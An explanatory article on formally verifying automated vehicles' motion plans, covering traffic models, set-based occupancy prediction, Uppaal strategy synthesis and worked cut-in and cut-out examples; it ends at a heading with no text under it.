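# Verified motion plans and moving traffic: what happens when a lead vehicle changes lanes

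## What does it mean to verify a motion plan?

An automated vehicle is a road vehicle in which a computer steers, accelerates and brakes in place of a human driver, on some or all roads. Several times a second, the computer produces a motion plan, which sets out the vehicle's path and speeds for the next few seconds. Verifying the plan means checking mathematically that every behaviour a model allows satisfies a stated property, usually that no collision occurs. The ego vehicle is the one whose plan is being checked, and the lead vehicle is the one directly ahead of it in its lane.

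Such a proof covers only the movements of other road users that the model includes. If the lead vehicle stays in its lane in the model but changes lanes on the road, the proof is still mathematically correct but no longer applies. How much this matters depends on which movements by other drivers the model includes and how soon the ego vehicle can detect the lane change and replan.

### The planning cycle

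A driverless car works in a loop. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes the one its robotaxis use. One component combines camera, lidar (laser ranging) and radar readings to identify objects and their properties. Another predicts how other road users will behave and generates trajectories for the car. The steering, motor and brakes carry out the chosen trajectory, and the loop repeats with new readings.

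The loop's timing depends on two intervals, which Gu (2024) sets separately in *Model Checking for Reinforcement Learning in Autonomous Driving*. The sensing period is the time between successive readings of the surroundings, and the decision period is the time between successive moments when the planner can choose a new action. Between decisions, the vehicle follows the last command even if its surroundings change. In *SanDRA*, Lin, Illing and Althoff (2025) use a simulator that advances 15 steps a second and a planner that chooses an action every third step, so the decision period is 0.2 seconds. A car at 30 m/s (108 km/h) covers six metres in that time. In *Fail-safe Motion Planning for Online Verification of Autonomous Vehicles Using Convex Optimization*, Pek and Althoff mention replanning rates of 20 times a second or higher, which would reduce the distance to 1.5 metres or less.

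A plan extends beyond the next decision, and the length of time it covers is called the planning horizon. In the simulations of Lin and colleagues, the horizon is 3 seconds or 1.6 seconds, depending on how the program predicts the other traffic. The trade magazine ADAS & Autonomous Vehicle International reports three to six seconds for software from Matthias Althoff's group at the Technical University of Munich. The vehicle therefore never drives most of a plan. With a horizon of 3 seconds and a decision period of 0.2 seconds, it drives the first fifteenth and can then replace the rest.

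Timing is part of a motion plan. Althoff and Dolan (2014) distinguish a path, which is only a set of points to follow, from a trajectory, which also fixes when the vehicle reaches each point (*Online Verification of Automated Road Vehicles Using Reachability Analysis*). A path across a junction isn't enough to check for collisions, because the vehicle could follow it arbitrarily slowly.

### A conditional guarantee

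Althoff and Dolan accept a plan as safe if the space the ego vehicle might occupy never overlaps the space any other road user might occupy, and they list the assumptions behind this conclusion. The sensors must detect every relevant road user, with measurement errors inside known bounds. The mathematical models of the ego vehicle and the traffic must cover all real behaviour relevant to a crash. The bounds on noise, disturbances and driver inputs must be wide enough; if they hold only with some probability, say 99.999%, the guarantee is also only probabilistic. Other road users must follow the traffic rules, at least until the system detects a violation.

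Verification therefore shows that no collision occurs if the vehicle model and the traffic model hold. When the traffic model assumes that others drive lawfully, the guarantee doesn't cover accidents they cause by breaking the rules. *Using online verification to prevent autonomous vehicles from causing accidents* uses the term legal safety for the property that an automated vehicle never causes an accident, even though others may make any move the rules permit. A car standing in a traffic jam, for example, cannot escape being hit from behind, even if its own plan has been verified.

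The assumptions about the vehicle are much easier to check than those about other drivers. Althoff and Dolan could drive a Cadillac through a double lane change and compare its measured position and heading with their vehicle model, but no comparable experiment can establish everything that other drivers might do.

Verification also has to cover the state the vehicle is in when the plan ends. A plan can be free of collisions for its full three seconds and still leave the vehicle travelling at 20 m/s, five metres behind a stationary lorry. Robotics researchers call this an inevitable collision state, because no steering or braking can avert the crash. Althoff and Dolan therefore accept a plan only if it comes with a further manoeuvre that stops the vehicle in a safe place.

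Testing, by contrast, samples cases. In *An Online Verification Framework for Motion Planning of Self-driving Vehicles*, Pek, Koschi and Althoff cite an estimate that self-driving vehicles need 440 million kilometres of test driving to show, with 95% confidence, that they perform better than humans. A fleet of 100 vehicles driving day and night would need 12.5 years to cover that distance, and would have to start again after each major software change. Pek and colleagues also estimate that there are about 10<sup>82</sup> distinct traffic situations, assuming ten surrounding road users, five lanes and only twenty possible values for each variable. Simulation is cheaper, but it also faces too many cases to cover. Althoff and Dolan note that the number of runs doubles with every added variable, even if one tries only the extreme values. A model with seven state variables and two inputs therefore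 needs 512 runs, not counting uncertain parameters, and those runs still leave out disturbances that vary over time.

Sampling is least reliable for rare failures. *Formal Safety Verification and Refinement for Generative Motion Planners* (2025) reports that, in tests on simulated robots, a million random simulations turned up only a few collisions, whereas a computation that enclosed all reachable states showed directly that collisions could happen. Road testing has one advantage over any proof, because the other drivers are real and some will do things that no modeller planned for.

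### Three families of method

A model checker explores every state that a model can reach and tests the property in each. *CommonUppRoad* (Gu, Tan and colleagues, 2024) translates driving scenes into input for Uppaal, an established model checker. Uppaal groups the infinitely many instants of continuous time into a finite number of symbolic states and searches them all. The search can establish whether any safe sequence of actions exists. It can also return a strategy, a rule giving the ego vehicle's permitted actions in each state, instead of one fixed path. If the model contains a safe strategy, the search will find one, and any strategy it finds is safe within the model. Ten short scenes took under thirty seconds each on a laptop, but computing time grew exponentially as the researchers lengthened the drive.

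Reachability analysis starts from every present state that the sensor readings allow, computes the set of all positions and speeds that a vehicle could have at each later moment, and then looks for overlaps. Exact sets are generally too hard to compute, so the program uses somewhat larger sets that enclose them. As a result, it may reject a safe plan, but it will not pass one that is unsafe under the model. *Formal methods to comply with rules of the road in autonomous driving*, a 2023 survey by Mehdipour, Althoff and colleagues, found this the most popular verification technique for automated vehicles. Pek, Koschi and Althoff concede that the unsafe regions grow quickly with time and can block the whole road over a long horizon.

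Theorem proving derives the property from premises about the vehicles in logical steps that software can check. One proof can cover any number of vehicles. Researchers wrote the proofs for the first formally correct vehicle-following controllers by hand, and later used theorem provers to avoid human error. Provers have usually needed a person to guide them, which is why Mehdipour and colleagues judged them unsuitable for checks aboard a moving car. The premises can also be hard to satisfy. Althoff and Dolan cite a proof for automated cruise control that assumes every vehicle on the road is automated.

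### Four traffic models

All these methods need a traffic model, which is a set of assumptions about how other road users can move. The strength of the guarantee from a successful check depends more on this model than on the choice of method. The list below gives four common kinds of traffic model, from the weakest guarantee to the strongest.

- **Fixed obstacles.** Everything else stays where it is now. This suits parked cars and barriers.
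- **Predefined trajectories.** Each vehicle follows one known course, which may be a recording of real traffic or a forecast such as "continues at its present speed".
- **Any lawful move.** Each vehicle may accelerate, brake and change lanes as it likes within the traffic rules. The check then uses an occupancy set for each vehicle: all the places it could be at a given time under the model.
- **Physics only.** The rules fall away, and only limits such as the greatest possible acceleration remain.

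A model of lawful movement differs from a model of merely possible movement in its explicit assumptions. Pek, Koschi and Althoff assume that a vehicle's acceleration has a maximum, which they set at 8 m/s², and that vehicles stop accelerating at a set top speed, do not reverse in a lane, and change lanes only into one with the same direction of travel. Dropping every assumption except the acceleration limit leaves a physics-only model.

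For example, an ego vehicle is driving at 20 m/s in the right lane of a road with two lanes in the same direction. Nothing is ahead of it in its lane, and it plans to hold its lane and speed for four seconds. In the left lane another car travels at the same speed, its rear bumper 12 metres ahead of the ego vehicle's front. If the model treats that car as a fixed obstacle, the ego vehicle passes beside it and the plan is free of collisions. If the car follows a predefined trajectory straight on at 20 m/s, the gap stays the same and the plan passes again. Under the lawful model, the car may also spend two seconds moving into the right lane and then brake at 8 m/s². The gap would close in another 1.7 seconds, within the four-second horizon, so the plan fails. It also fails under the physics-only model, which allows the same movement.

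If the left lane carries oncoming traffic, the lawful model keeps an approaching car on its own side, and the same plan passes. Under the physics-only model, the car may swerve across, so the plan fails, as would almost any plan for meeting another car on an undivided road. Althoff and Dolan say they assume lawful traffic "in order to obtain practical results". The assumption also has a legal motive. Pek and Althoff observe that if a collision occurs, the operator can show that another road user broke a rule.

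The ranking does not always hold at its lower end. Suppose the ego vehicle follows a lead vehicle at a distance of 40 metres, both travel at 20 m/s, and the ego vehicle plans to hold its speed for 2.5 seconds. It will drive 50 metres, going through the lead vehicle's current position, which the fixed-obstacle model counts as a collision. But even if the lead vehicle brakes at 8 m/s² throughout, the two vehicles will be 15 metres apart at the end.

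On the first road, the plan fails because of a cut-in, in which another vehicle moves into the ego vehicle's lane just ahead of it. In a cut-out, the lead vehicle leaves the lane and may reveal something slower or stationary ahead. This adds a separate difficulty, because the model may not have included the revealed object at all. Mehdipour and colleagues say that either the ego vehicle must detect vehicles further ahead or the verification must assume a standing obstacle in the hidden stretch of road. They also note that some published proofs assume that the lead vehicle travels at a constant speed, and that these would not necessarily prove safety in traffic that includes human drivers.

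Lin and colleagues compared two traffic models in simulation. In their system, a language model proposes manoeuvres for the ego vehicle, and a program carries out the first one it can verify by reachability analysis. When the program checked the proposals against a constant-speed forecast of the other traffic, the ego vehicle finished without a collision in 83%, 73% and 83% of runs in three motorway settings. When it checked them against sets of possible movements, every run finished without a collision. Each figure rests on only thirty runs, and the traffic model may not explain the whole difference, because the constant-speed version checked 3 seconds ahead and the set-based version 1.6. Still, the vehicle had collisions under the constant-speed forecast even though its manoeuvres went through a verification step first.

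### Before driving and during driving

Engineers can verify a controller before the vehicle goes on the road, or the vehicle can verify each plan as it drives. Verification at design time can take hours and use human help. It suits tasks with a limited range of situations, especially following another vehicle and keeping to a lane. General driving involves too wide a range, so verification at design time may miss a situation that matters. Online verification, done while driving, starts from the traffic the sensors have just measured and covers only the ways it could develop from there, whereas monitoring checks only the one course of events taking place.

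In each planning cycle of Pek, Koschi and Althoff's scheme, the program predicts the occupancy sets of the surrounding traffic, computes an emergency manoeuvre (the fail-safe trajectory) that branches off the intended plan, verifies the combination and passes it to the controls. A new plan replaces the old one only after passing the check. Otherwise the vehicle keeps to its last verified plan, including the emergency manoeuvre at the end. Because the vehicle keeps moving during the check, Althoff and Dolan make each new plan branch off from the point the vehicle will have reached when the check is complete.

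Verification must therefore be fast for the approach to work. Lin and colleagues measured an average verification time of 33 milliseconds on a desktop computer. In *Anytime Safety Verification of Autonomous Vehicles*, Gruber and Althoff handle crowded scenes by computing a coarse, cautious answer first and refining it while time remains. *Fast Direction-Conditioned Reachability for Motion Prediction Under Model Uncertainty* (2026) recomputes both the reachable sets of other vehicles and the ego vehicle's path at every update. Among deployed systems, Waymo describes a separate onboard layer that verifies the trajectories its generative model produces, but does not state which movements of other road users that layer allows for.

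Repeating the check also lets the traffic model change during the drive. CommonRoad's *SPOT*, a program that computes occupancy sets, drops the assumption of lawful behaviour for an individual road user as soon as it detects a violation. That road user's occupancy set then grows, leaving less space for the ego vehicle. This correction can come only after the violation, so until the next check is complete, the ego vehicle follows a plan whose proof assumed that the other driver would obey the rule.

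## Why can a verified plan fail when the lead vehicle changes lanes?

A verified plan can fail when the lead vehicle changes lanes, even if that vehicle's driver breaks no rule. The model checker may have shown only that a safe drive is possible, which can depend on what the other drivers happen to do. The ego vehicle needs a way of driving that stays safe whatever they do. The model may also be incomplete, so that a proof covers everything the lead vehicle could do in its lane but leaves out the stationary car in front of it.

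### A safe path and a safe strategy

Let *e* be the ego vehicle's sequence of moves and *o* the moves of all the other road users. Let safe(*e*, *o*, *t*) mean that these moves together produce no collision at time *t*. A safe path exists if

∃*e* ∃*o* ∀*t*: safe(*e*, *o*, *t*).

In words, there is some combination of moves by the ego vehicle and the other vehicles that never leads to a collision. A search for such a path can choose the other vehicles' moves (*o*) as freely as the ego vehicle's (*e*), so it can succeed by having the lead vehicle hold a steady speed or pull out of the way at a convenient moment.

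A safe strategy exists if

∃*σ* ∀*o* ∀*t*: safe(*σ*(*o*), *o*, *t*).

Here *σ* is a rule that picks the ego vehicle's next move from what has happened so far, and *σ*(*o*) is the sequence of moves it produces against *o*. The rule cannot use the others' future moves, and the same rule must work against every *o* in the traffic model.

If the ego vehicle has a safe strategy, it also has a safe path for every *o*, because following the strategy against that *o* produces such a path. But having a safe path for every *o* does not guarantee a safe strategy. Suppose the ego vehicle is closing on a slower lead vehicle in the right lane of a road with two lanes in the same direction, and is already too close to avoid it by braking. Each vehicle can stay in the right lane or move to the left one, and they choose at the same moment.

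| | Lead vehicle stays right | Lead vehicle moves left |
|---|---|---|
| **Ego vehicle stays right** | Collision | No collision |
| **Ego vehicle moves left** | No collision | Collision |

Two of the four outcomes are safe, so a safe path exists. A planner that forecasts "the lead vehicle stays right" will return the move to the left, with a proof that is correct for that forecast. But neither of the ego vehicle's moves is safe against both moves the lead vehicle could make, so there is no safe strategy. Each move by the lead vehicle has a safe response (∀*o* ∃*e* ∀*t*: safe(*e*, *o*, *t*)), but the ego vehicle can use it only if it learns the lead vehicle's move before committing to its own.

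Checking a plan against occupancy sets imposes a stricter condition than either of these, because it tests one fixed plan against everything the other vehicles might do: ∃*e* ∀*o* ∀*t*: safe(*e*, *o*, *t*). It can reject a plan even when the ego vehicle could have stayed safe by reacting along the way. A strategy includes those reactions, so it can permit maneuvers that this check would reject.

Some recent tools still search for paths. In *Hybrid Spatiotemporal Logic for Automotive Applications*, Tulcan, Bohrer and colleagues (2026) divide a motorway into a grid of cells. The user describes the drive in a logical formula, and their model checker lists the sequences of positions that satisfy it. In one example, the ego vehicle has a road hazard ahead and another vehicle beside it on the right, and must end up in the right lane behind that vehicle. The formula doesn't restrict where the other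 vehicle is in the meantime, so the search can put it wherever the manoeuvre requires. The researchers acknowledge that this makes the example less realistic, and they let the user add assumptions about movement, such as that the other vehicle advances by one cell or stays put at each step. These assumptions make the other vehicle's movement plausible, but the search still selects which of the plausible moves it makes.

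This suits offline test-case generation, the main use Tulcan and colleagues propose, because a test case only has to be possible. They also suggest passing the results to later planning stages as high-level motion plans, but such a plan has no guarantee against moves the search did not select.

### Driving as a timed game

One can find a strategy by treating the drive as a game between the ego vehicle and everyone else. In the model checker Uppaal, the modeller draws each vehicle as a timed automaton, a diagram of states joined by arrows called edges, with clocks that limit when the vehicle can change state. Uppaal's *Syntax of Controller Synthesis* distinguishes controllable edges, drawn as solid lines, from uncontrollable edges, drawn as dashed lines. The ego vehicle's planner decides whether to take the controllable edges, while the uncontrollable ones belong to the environment, here the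 other road users. The clocks make this a timed game, in which a move that is safe now may be too late a fifth of a second from now.

The modeller then enters a query such as `control: A[] safe`. Uppaal searches for a rule for choosing solid edges that keeps the property true for every sequence of dashed edges. The search treats the lead vehicle as an opponent, without assuming that its driver wants a crash, because a rule that keeps the property true against the worst move at every step also does so against every other move.

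The returned strategy is permissive, meaning it may allow several safe actions in the same state. It also does not require progress, so an ego vehicle that stands still forever satisfies the query if nothing can hit it there.

A worked example from Uppaal applies this to adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set speed and a safe distance from the vehicle ahead. The ego vehicle follows one other vehicle in a single lane, and both choose an acceleration once a second. The ego vehicle chooses first, and the front vehicle may then make the choice that is worst for the ego vehicle. If the ego vehicle chooses at random, the distance falls to 5 units or less within 100 seconds in about 85% of runs, but Uppaal finds a strategy that keeps the distance above 5 whatever the front vehicle does.

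The guarantee holds for every pattern of braking and accelerating in the model. But the model doesn't allow the front vehicle to leave the lane, and it includes no third vehicle that could enter the lane or be standing further ahead.

### Gu's four queries

Engineers often train a driving program by reinforcement learning, in which the program tries actions in simulation and receives rewards for good results. This training is a waste of time if the scene has no safe solution, so Gu first runs four queries on the model, using the difference between paths and strategies.

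| Query | Form in Uppaal | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Qa | `Pr[<=MAXT]{...}` | The probability that a value in the control software differs too much from the physical value |
| Qb | `E[] !collide() && !offroad()` | Whether some path never involves a collision or leaving the road |
| Qc | `E<> !collide() && !offroad() && goal()` | Whether some path reaches the goal safely |
| Qd | `control: A[] !collide() && !offroad()` | Whether some strategy avoids collisions and stays on the road whatever the others do |

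Qa comes first because the other three queries use the software's rounded, periodically updated values. If those values differ too much from the physical ones, for example because the sensing period is too long, a strategy that is safe in the model may be unsafe on the road, and Gu sees no point in running the other queries.

Qb and Qc both start with E, which Uppaal's *Semantics of the Symbolic Queries* defines as "there exists a path". A path is a sequence of transitions of the whole model, and it can follow dashed edges as well as solid ones. So if either query succeeds, the ego vehicle and the other vehicles can together produce a safe drive.

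Qc uses E<>, which Uppaal defines as requiring only one reachable state that satisfies the condition. Read literally, Qc succeeds if the ego vehicle can be at its goal, on the road and not colliding at that moment, even if it hit something on the way. Gu describes the query as finding a path that reaches the destination safely, but this is true only if the model stops at a collision or keeps a record of it. Uppaal also has a strategy query, `A[ safe U goal ]`, where U means "until", which requires safety at every moment up to arrival.

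Suppose Qa shows acceptable errors, Qb and Qc succeed, and Qd fails. Gu attributes this to moving obstacles, such as the lead vehicle, which can make the ego vehicle deviate from the path that Qb or Qc found. That path includes specific moves by both the ego vehicle and the lead vehicle. If the lead vehicle does something else, the ego vehicle may have to leave the path, and there may be no safe way to continue from its new position. In the two-lane example, Qb would find "ego vehicle moves left, lead vehicle stays right", but this plan can fail if the lead vehicle moves left too.

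If Qd fails, then for every rule the ego vehicle could follow, some sequence of moves by other traffic leads to an unsafe situation (∀*σ* ∃*o* ∃*t*: not safe(*σ*(*o*), *o*, *t*)). Qd doesn't account for how likely those moves are, so it fails even if the only dangerous move is one that drivers almost never make.

Gu offers two remedies, and both work in the example. The first is to change the ego vehicle's behaviour. If it starts braking earlier, while it can still stop behind the lead vehicle, braking in the right lane is safe whichever lane the lead vehicle chooses. The second is to shorten the decision period, which gives the ego vehicle more chances to avoid moving obstacles. If it can detect which lane the lead vehicle is taking while it still has room to act, using the other lane is a safe strategy. Shorter periods do not help if the ego vehicle has already run out of room when the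 lead vehicle moves.

Even when Qd succeeds, the result covers only the behaviour allowed by the traffic model. Gu states that the moving obstacles in these scenes usually follow predefined trajectories, and the model lets them change speed and heading only at waypoints. If every other vehicle has exactly one trajectory and nothing else in the model varies, then "whatever the others do" covers a single case and the two formulas are equivalent. So Qd can fail where Qb succeeds only if the modeller has given the environment some choice. Gu remarks that uncertain behaviour, such as varying speeds, would be easy to add, but does not pursue it. The paper's experiment, a left turn at a junction, did yield a safe strategy, so Gu explains how Qd could fail after Qb succeeds but does not show a scene in which this happens.

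An earlier study from the same university, *Model Checking Collision Avoidance of Nonlinear Autonomous Vehicles*, found that freely moving obstacles could defeat an existing collision-avoidance algorithm. The algorithm steers a vehicle as if magnetic forces acted between it and the obstacles. Gu, Seceleanu and colleagues let moving obstacles start from many positions, excluding those so close that no vehicle could have avoided a collision, and change direction and acceleration every few sampling periods. The model checker tried all the combinations, and at first the algorithm failed in every scene. In one failure, the forces drew the vehicle towards a slower obstacle. In another, the vehicle met an obstacle head-on, backed away along the same line until it reached the edge of the map, and was hit there. After the researchers repaired both faults, the algorithm avoided every collision with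 one moving obstacle but failed with two.

### What CommonUppRoad's experiment tested

Gu runs these queries in CommonUppRoad. Gu and colleagues take its scenes from CommonRoad, a public collection of driving scenes and tools. A CommonRoad file contains the lanes, the fixed obstacles, the ego vehicle's goal and the other vehicles. It can describe another vehicle's movement as a known trajectory, as occupancy sets or as a probability distribution. CommonUppRoad converts the lanes, fixed obstacles and goal into constants, and the vehicles into timed games. One function checks for collisions by covering each vehicle's outline with circles and measuring the distances between the circles' centres. Another checks whether the ego vehicle's corners are within the lanes.

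The program then constructs a strategy in two steps. First, an exhaustive search collects all the safe actions in every state, including wasteful ones such as waiting at a junction until the time is nearly up. Reinforcement learning then simulates many drives using only these actions and learns which of them lead to the goal. The program can also skip the search and learn without restrictions, but the resulting strategy has no guarantee, so the researchers verify it afterwards and train again if it fails.

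CommonUppRoad can export the resulting strategy as a decision tree, which gives an action for whatever state the ego vehicle is in, or as a trajectory that CommonRoad can display. Only the tree lets the ego vehicle respond to other vehicles. The trajectory records what the strategy did against one particular set of their moves, so a vehicle that drove it as a fixed plan would follow the same path even if the others moved differently.

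Gu and colleagues tested ten scenes, ranging from simple to complex. In all ten, Uppaal found a safe path and a safe strategy, and the learning step then produced a plan that reached the goal. However, the researchers had capped every drive at ten time units and placed the goals close to the starting points. In nine scenes, the other moving vehicles were far from the ego vehicle as it approached its goal. In the remaining scene they were nearby, and that scene took the longest to compute.

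The researchers presented this as a test of usability, and it shows that the program can convert varied scenes and return plans for them. It provides very little evidence about lane changes. In nine of the scenes, hardly any other road user could force the ego vehicle off its path, and there was no scene where the search for a path succeeded but the search for a strategy failed.

### Cut-outs

A cut-out happened in Culver City, California, in 2018, when a Tesla using its driver-assistance system hit a parked fire engine after the vehicle ahead changed lanes.

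Suppose the ego vehicle and the lead vehicle are both travelling at 25 m/s (90 km/h), and a stopped car in their lane is hidden from the ego vehicle's sensors. The lead vehicle swerves late, and when it clears the lane, its rear is 37.5 metres (1.5 seconds) short of the stopped car. The ego vehicle travels 12.5 metres during its 0.5-second reaction time. It then brakes at 6 m/s² and needs another 25²/(2 × 6) = 52.1 metres to stop, for a total stopping distance of 64.6 metres.

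If the ego vehicle was following at a distance of 50 metres, the stopped car is 50 + 37.5 = 87.5 metres ahead when it comes into view, and the ego vehicle stops with 22.9 metres to spare. If it was following at 25 metres, the stopped car is only 62.5 metres ahead. The ego vehicle then has 50 metres left to brake after the reaction time, so it hits the car at √(25² − 2 × 6 × 50) = 5 m/s, or 18 km/h.

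Yet a 25-metre gap would have been more than enough if the lead vehicle had stayed in the lane and braked at the same 6 m/s². Both vehicles would have needed 52.1 metres to brake to a stop, so the gap would have shrunk only by the 12.5 metres the ego vehicle covered while reacting. That would have left 12.5 metres between them.

The difference arises because the lead vehicle can steer around an obstacle that it could not have stopped for. For the ego vehicle, the stopped car is like a lead vehicle that brakes to rest within 37.5 metres, which would take a deceleration of 8.3 m/s², more than the 8 m/s² that Pek, Koschi and Althoff allow other vehicles. If the lead vehicle swerved with its rear 20 metres short of the stopped car, the equivalent deceleration would be 15.6 m/s², which is more than any ordinary car's brakes and tyres can achieve. The ego vehicle, following at 25 metres, would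 hit the stopped car at about 15 m/s. A plan that is safe against the lead vehicle's hardest possible braking can therefore still fail when that vehicle leaves the lane.

Running Qd does not necessarily reveal this problem. If the model omits the stopped car, the strategy is safe for a road without it. If the scene file includes the car, the strategy may use its position from the start, and could brake before the real vehicle's sensors can detect the car behind the lead vehicle. Uppaal's syntax has a separate form of the control query for partial observation, in which the modeller lists what the controller can observe, but Qd does not use it.

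### Two vehicles entering the same lane

The ego vehicle may also start to overtake just as the lead vehicle moves into the same lane. The table of four outcomes shows this case. It is more likely than a forecast of steady driving would suggest, because both vehicles often have the same reason to move. If a slow lorry is holding up the lead vehicle, both the ego vehicle's planner and the lead vehicle's driver will prefer the left lane, so the forecast that the lead vehicle "stays in its lane" is least reliable when the planner depends on it.

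If all the vehicles are automated, they can avoid the conflict by following a common protocol. Schwammberger (2018) verified one in *Introducing Liveness into Multi-lane Spatial Logic lane change controllers using UPPAAL*. A car first claims a space in its target lane, much as a driver uses the indicator. The space covers the car's body and its braking distance. If the claim overlaps any other car's claim or reserved space, the car withdraws it. Otherwise, the car turns the claim into a reservation and changes lanes. Schwammberger used Uppaal to confirm that no two reservations ever overlap in a model with three cars and four lanes.

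The search also exposed a fault unrelated to collisions: two cars that wanted the same lane could keep claiming it and withdrawing forever, without either changing lanes. Schwammberger made each car wait a varying time before trying again and then verified that both eventually succeed.

This approach narrows *o*, the set of moves the other cars can make, instead of finding a strategy that works against all of them. Every car has to follow the protocol and know about the other cars' claims. The model doesn't cover human drivers who change lanes without indicating or as soon as they indicate. It also doesn't cover differences in speed, because Schwammberger gave all the cars the same constant speed to study lane changes separately from rear-end collisions.

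### Cut-ins

In a cut-in, another vehicle takes the lead vehicle's place, though the lead vehicle may do nothing unusual. Schwammberger raises this problem with the one-lane cruise-control example. Tracking the distance to the front car is not enough, because cars in neighbouring lanes may move in front of the ego vehicle at any time. The proof covers the distance to one particular vehicle, which may stop being the lead vehicle halfway through the plan.

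With the numbers from the cut-out example, the ego vehicle needs a gap of at least 12.5 metres in case the vehicle ahead brakes at 6 m/s². It follows at 25 metres, twice that distance. If another car travelling at the same speed cuts in 10 metres ahead and then brakes at 6 m/s², the ego vehicle will hit it, even though its gap to the original lead vehicle was safe throughout.

A car that cuts in has usually been visible in the next lane beforehand, unlike the stopped car in a cut-out. The modeller can therefore include it with uncontrollable edges for changing lanes, and a successful Qd would then cover the cut-in. But the search can become too large, because every neighbouring car adds its own automata and clocks to the model. In Schwammberger's lane-change model, adding a fourth car raised the time to verify one property from 2.7 seconds to 1,025 seconds. With a fifth car, Uppaal had not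 finished after a day.

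## How can verification cover everything other drivers might do?

Set-based prediction computes a separate occupancy set for each road user instead of exploring combinations of their moves. Its computing time therefore grows only in proportion to the number of road users, whereas a model checker slows down sharply with each added car.

### Computing an occupancy set

Althoff and Dolan computed occupancy sets for single lanes. In *Set-Based Prediction of Traffic Participants on Arbitrary Road Networks*, Althoff and Magdici extended the method to forks and roads with several lanes. In 2017, Koschi and Althoff presented SPOT, open-source software that added intersections and oncoming lanes.

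The calculation starts from the sensor readings and their possible errors. In one of Althoff and Dolan's scenes, the measured position of an oncoming car could be off by up to 5 metres in either direction along the road, and its speed could be anywhere from 6 to 8 m/s. The set of possible positions is therefore 10 metres long at first, and the uncertainty about speed adds another 2 metres every second, even if the driver holds a constant speed.

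Next comes the limit on acceleration. Tyre grip restricts how hard a car can speed up, brake or turn. If the limit is *a*, the car's position is *p* and its velocity is *v*, then after a time *t* the car's centre must lie inside a circle with

centre *p* + *vt* and radius ½*at*².

SPOT's examples use an acceleration limit of 8 m/s², which suits a good, dry road. A car 2 metres wide in the middle of a 3.5-metre lane is 0.75 metres from the lane marking on each side. At 8 m/s² it can cover that distance in √(2 × 0.75 / 8) = 0.43 seconds, so its occupancy set reaches the neighbouring lane by then.

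The circle includes movements that no lawful driver would make, such as reversing down a motorway. SPOT therefore makes a separate calculation along the lanes, using the lawful traffic model's limits on reversing, top speed and lane changes. To account for engine power, it also limits the car's forward acceleration to *a* × *v*<sub>S</sub> / *v* above a certain speed *v*<sub>S</sub>. The front of the set follows the inside of each bend, because a driver who cuts the corners gets furthest.

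SPOT keeps only the area where the circle and the lane calculation overlap. Each contains every position a lawful driver could reach, plus some the driver could not, so the overlap still contains every reachable position. If a modeller forgets a traffic rule, the set becomes larger than necessary, which may rule out a usable plan for the ego vehicle but cannot cause an unsafe one to be accepted.

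No program can test infinitely many instants, so SPOT draws a polygon around all the positions a car could occupy during a short interval, such as half a second. A plan passes if

*O*<sub>ego</sub>(*τ*) ∩ *O*<sub>*i*</sub>(*τ*) = ∅ for every time interval *τ* and every other road user *i*.

Verification requires that the space the ego vehicle might occupy never overlaps the space anyone else might occupy during the same interval. The ego vehicle also needs a set of possible positions, because it never follows its plan exactly. Althoff and Dolan computed this set from bounds on sensor noise and road disturbances. If two sets overlap, Althoff and Magdici split the interval in half and test again, since the two vehicles may occupy the shared space at different moments.

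Althoff and Magdici compared their sets with recordings of 1,074 vehicles on a motorway in Los Angeles. They predicted two seconds ahead from each recorded moment, and no vehicle left its set. The recordings cover 45 minutes on 600 metres of road, so they contain few of the extreme manoeuvres that the sets are meant to cover. To test those, Althoff and Magdici steered a detailed computer model of a BMW through many combinations of braking, accelerating and turning. The simulated car came close to the edges of the sets in every time interval, which suggests that the sets are not much larger than they need to be.

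### Why long plans fail

An occupancy set grows with the square of time. If a car can accelerate or brake at up to 5 m/s² and has no speed cap, then after *t* seconds it can be up to 2.5*t*² metres ahead of or behind where it would be at constant speed. The set of its possible positions along the road is therefore 5 metres long after one second, 20 after two, 45 after three and 80 after four.

For example, an ego vehicle might follow a lead vehicle at a distance of 30 metres, with both travelling at 20 m/s, and plan to hold its speed. The rear edge of the lead vehicle's set gets 22.5 metres closer to the ego vehicle in three seconds and 40 metres closer in four. A three-second plan therefore passes verification and a four-second plan fails, although both describe the same drive and the driver ahead may have no intention of braking. Cars in neighbouring lanes make it even harder for a plan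 to pass, because their sets also spread sideways.

Althoff and Magdici therefore plan over two horizons. They base a long plan on an ordinary forecast of the most likely traffic, and use the sets to check only its beginning, together with an emergency manoeuvre (the fail-safe trajectory). In a simulated drive, the long plan covered 5 seconds, and the vehicle committed to only the first 0.2 seconds at a time. The researchers altered a recorded car's path so that the car swerved twice towards the ego vehicle's lane. The long plan still passed the check after the first swerve but failed it after the second, so the ego vehicle started the emergency manoeuvre and avoided a collision.

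### Shrinking the sets

Tighter assumptions also shrink the set of positions a car could reach. *Set-based Prediction of Traffic Participants Considering Occlusions and Traffic Rules* (Koschi and Althoff, 2020) assumes that engine power starts to limit a car's acceleration at 7 m/s. At 20 m/s, a car with a grip limit of 8 m/s² can accelerate at only 2.8 m/s². In two seconds it gets about 5 metres further than it would at constant speed, compared with 16 metres if only grip limited it. This moves the front of the set back but leaves the rear unchanged, because the driver can still brake at 8 m/s².

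Other limits come from the Vienna Convention on Road Traffic, an international treaty. Koschi and Althoff assume that drivers stay below 1.2 times the speed limit, keep to the road and give way where they must. For cut-ins, the most important assumption is that nobody merges too closely in front of the ego vehicle. Without it, almost any car in the next lane could block the road ahead, and the ego vehicle could hardly ever overtake.

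SPOT uses the two vehicles' speeds, their braking and the ego vehicle's reaction time, which it takes to be 0.3 seconds, to calculate the distance that a merging driver must leave. If both vehicles travel at 20 m/s and can brake equally hard, the distance is 6 metres. Koschi and Althoff raised the reaction time to 1 second, which increases the distance. They also allowed for a driver who merges at a lawful distance and then brakes hard. Requiring a longer distance lets more of the ego vehicle's plans pass verification, but the proof then covers fewer of the cut-ins that real drivers make.

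Sets can also shrink because vehicles block each other. In *Interaction-Aware Occupancy Prediction of Road Vehicles*, Koschi and Althoff consider an ego vehicle that has to pull out around an obstacle on a rural road with one lane in each direction. A truck is approaching at 8.3 m/s, with a car behind it at 28 m/s. If the two are predicted separately, the car's set extends beyond the front of the truck's set, as if the car could drive through the truck. Their program sorts the vehicles by position and removes the part of the car's set that the car could reach only by passing the truck.

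The technique removed little more than the length of the truck with a grip limit of 8 m/s², but with a limit of 2.5 m/s², as on snow, it removed enough to let the ego vehicle overtake safely. It doesn't help on roads with several lanes in the same direction, because the following car can go around, so it is of little use on motorways, where lead vehicles change lanes most freely.

### When a driver breaks a rule

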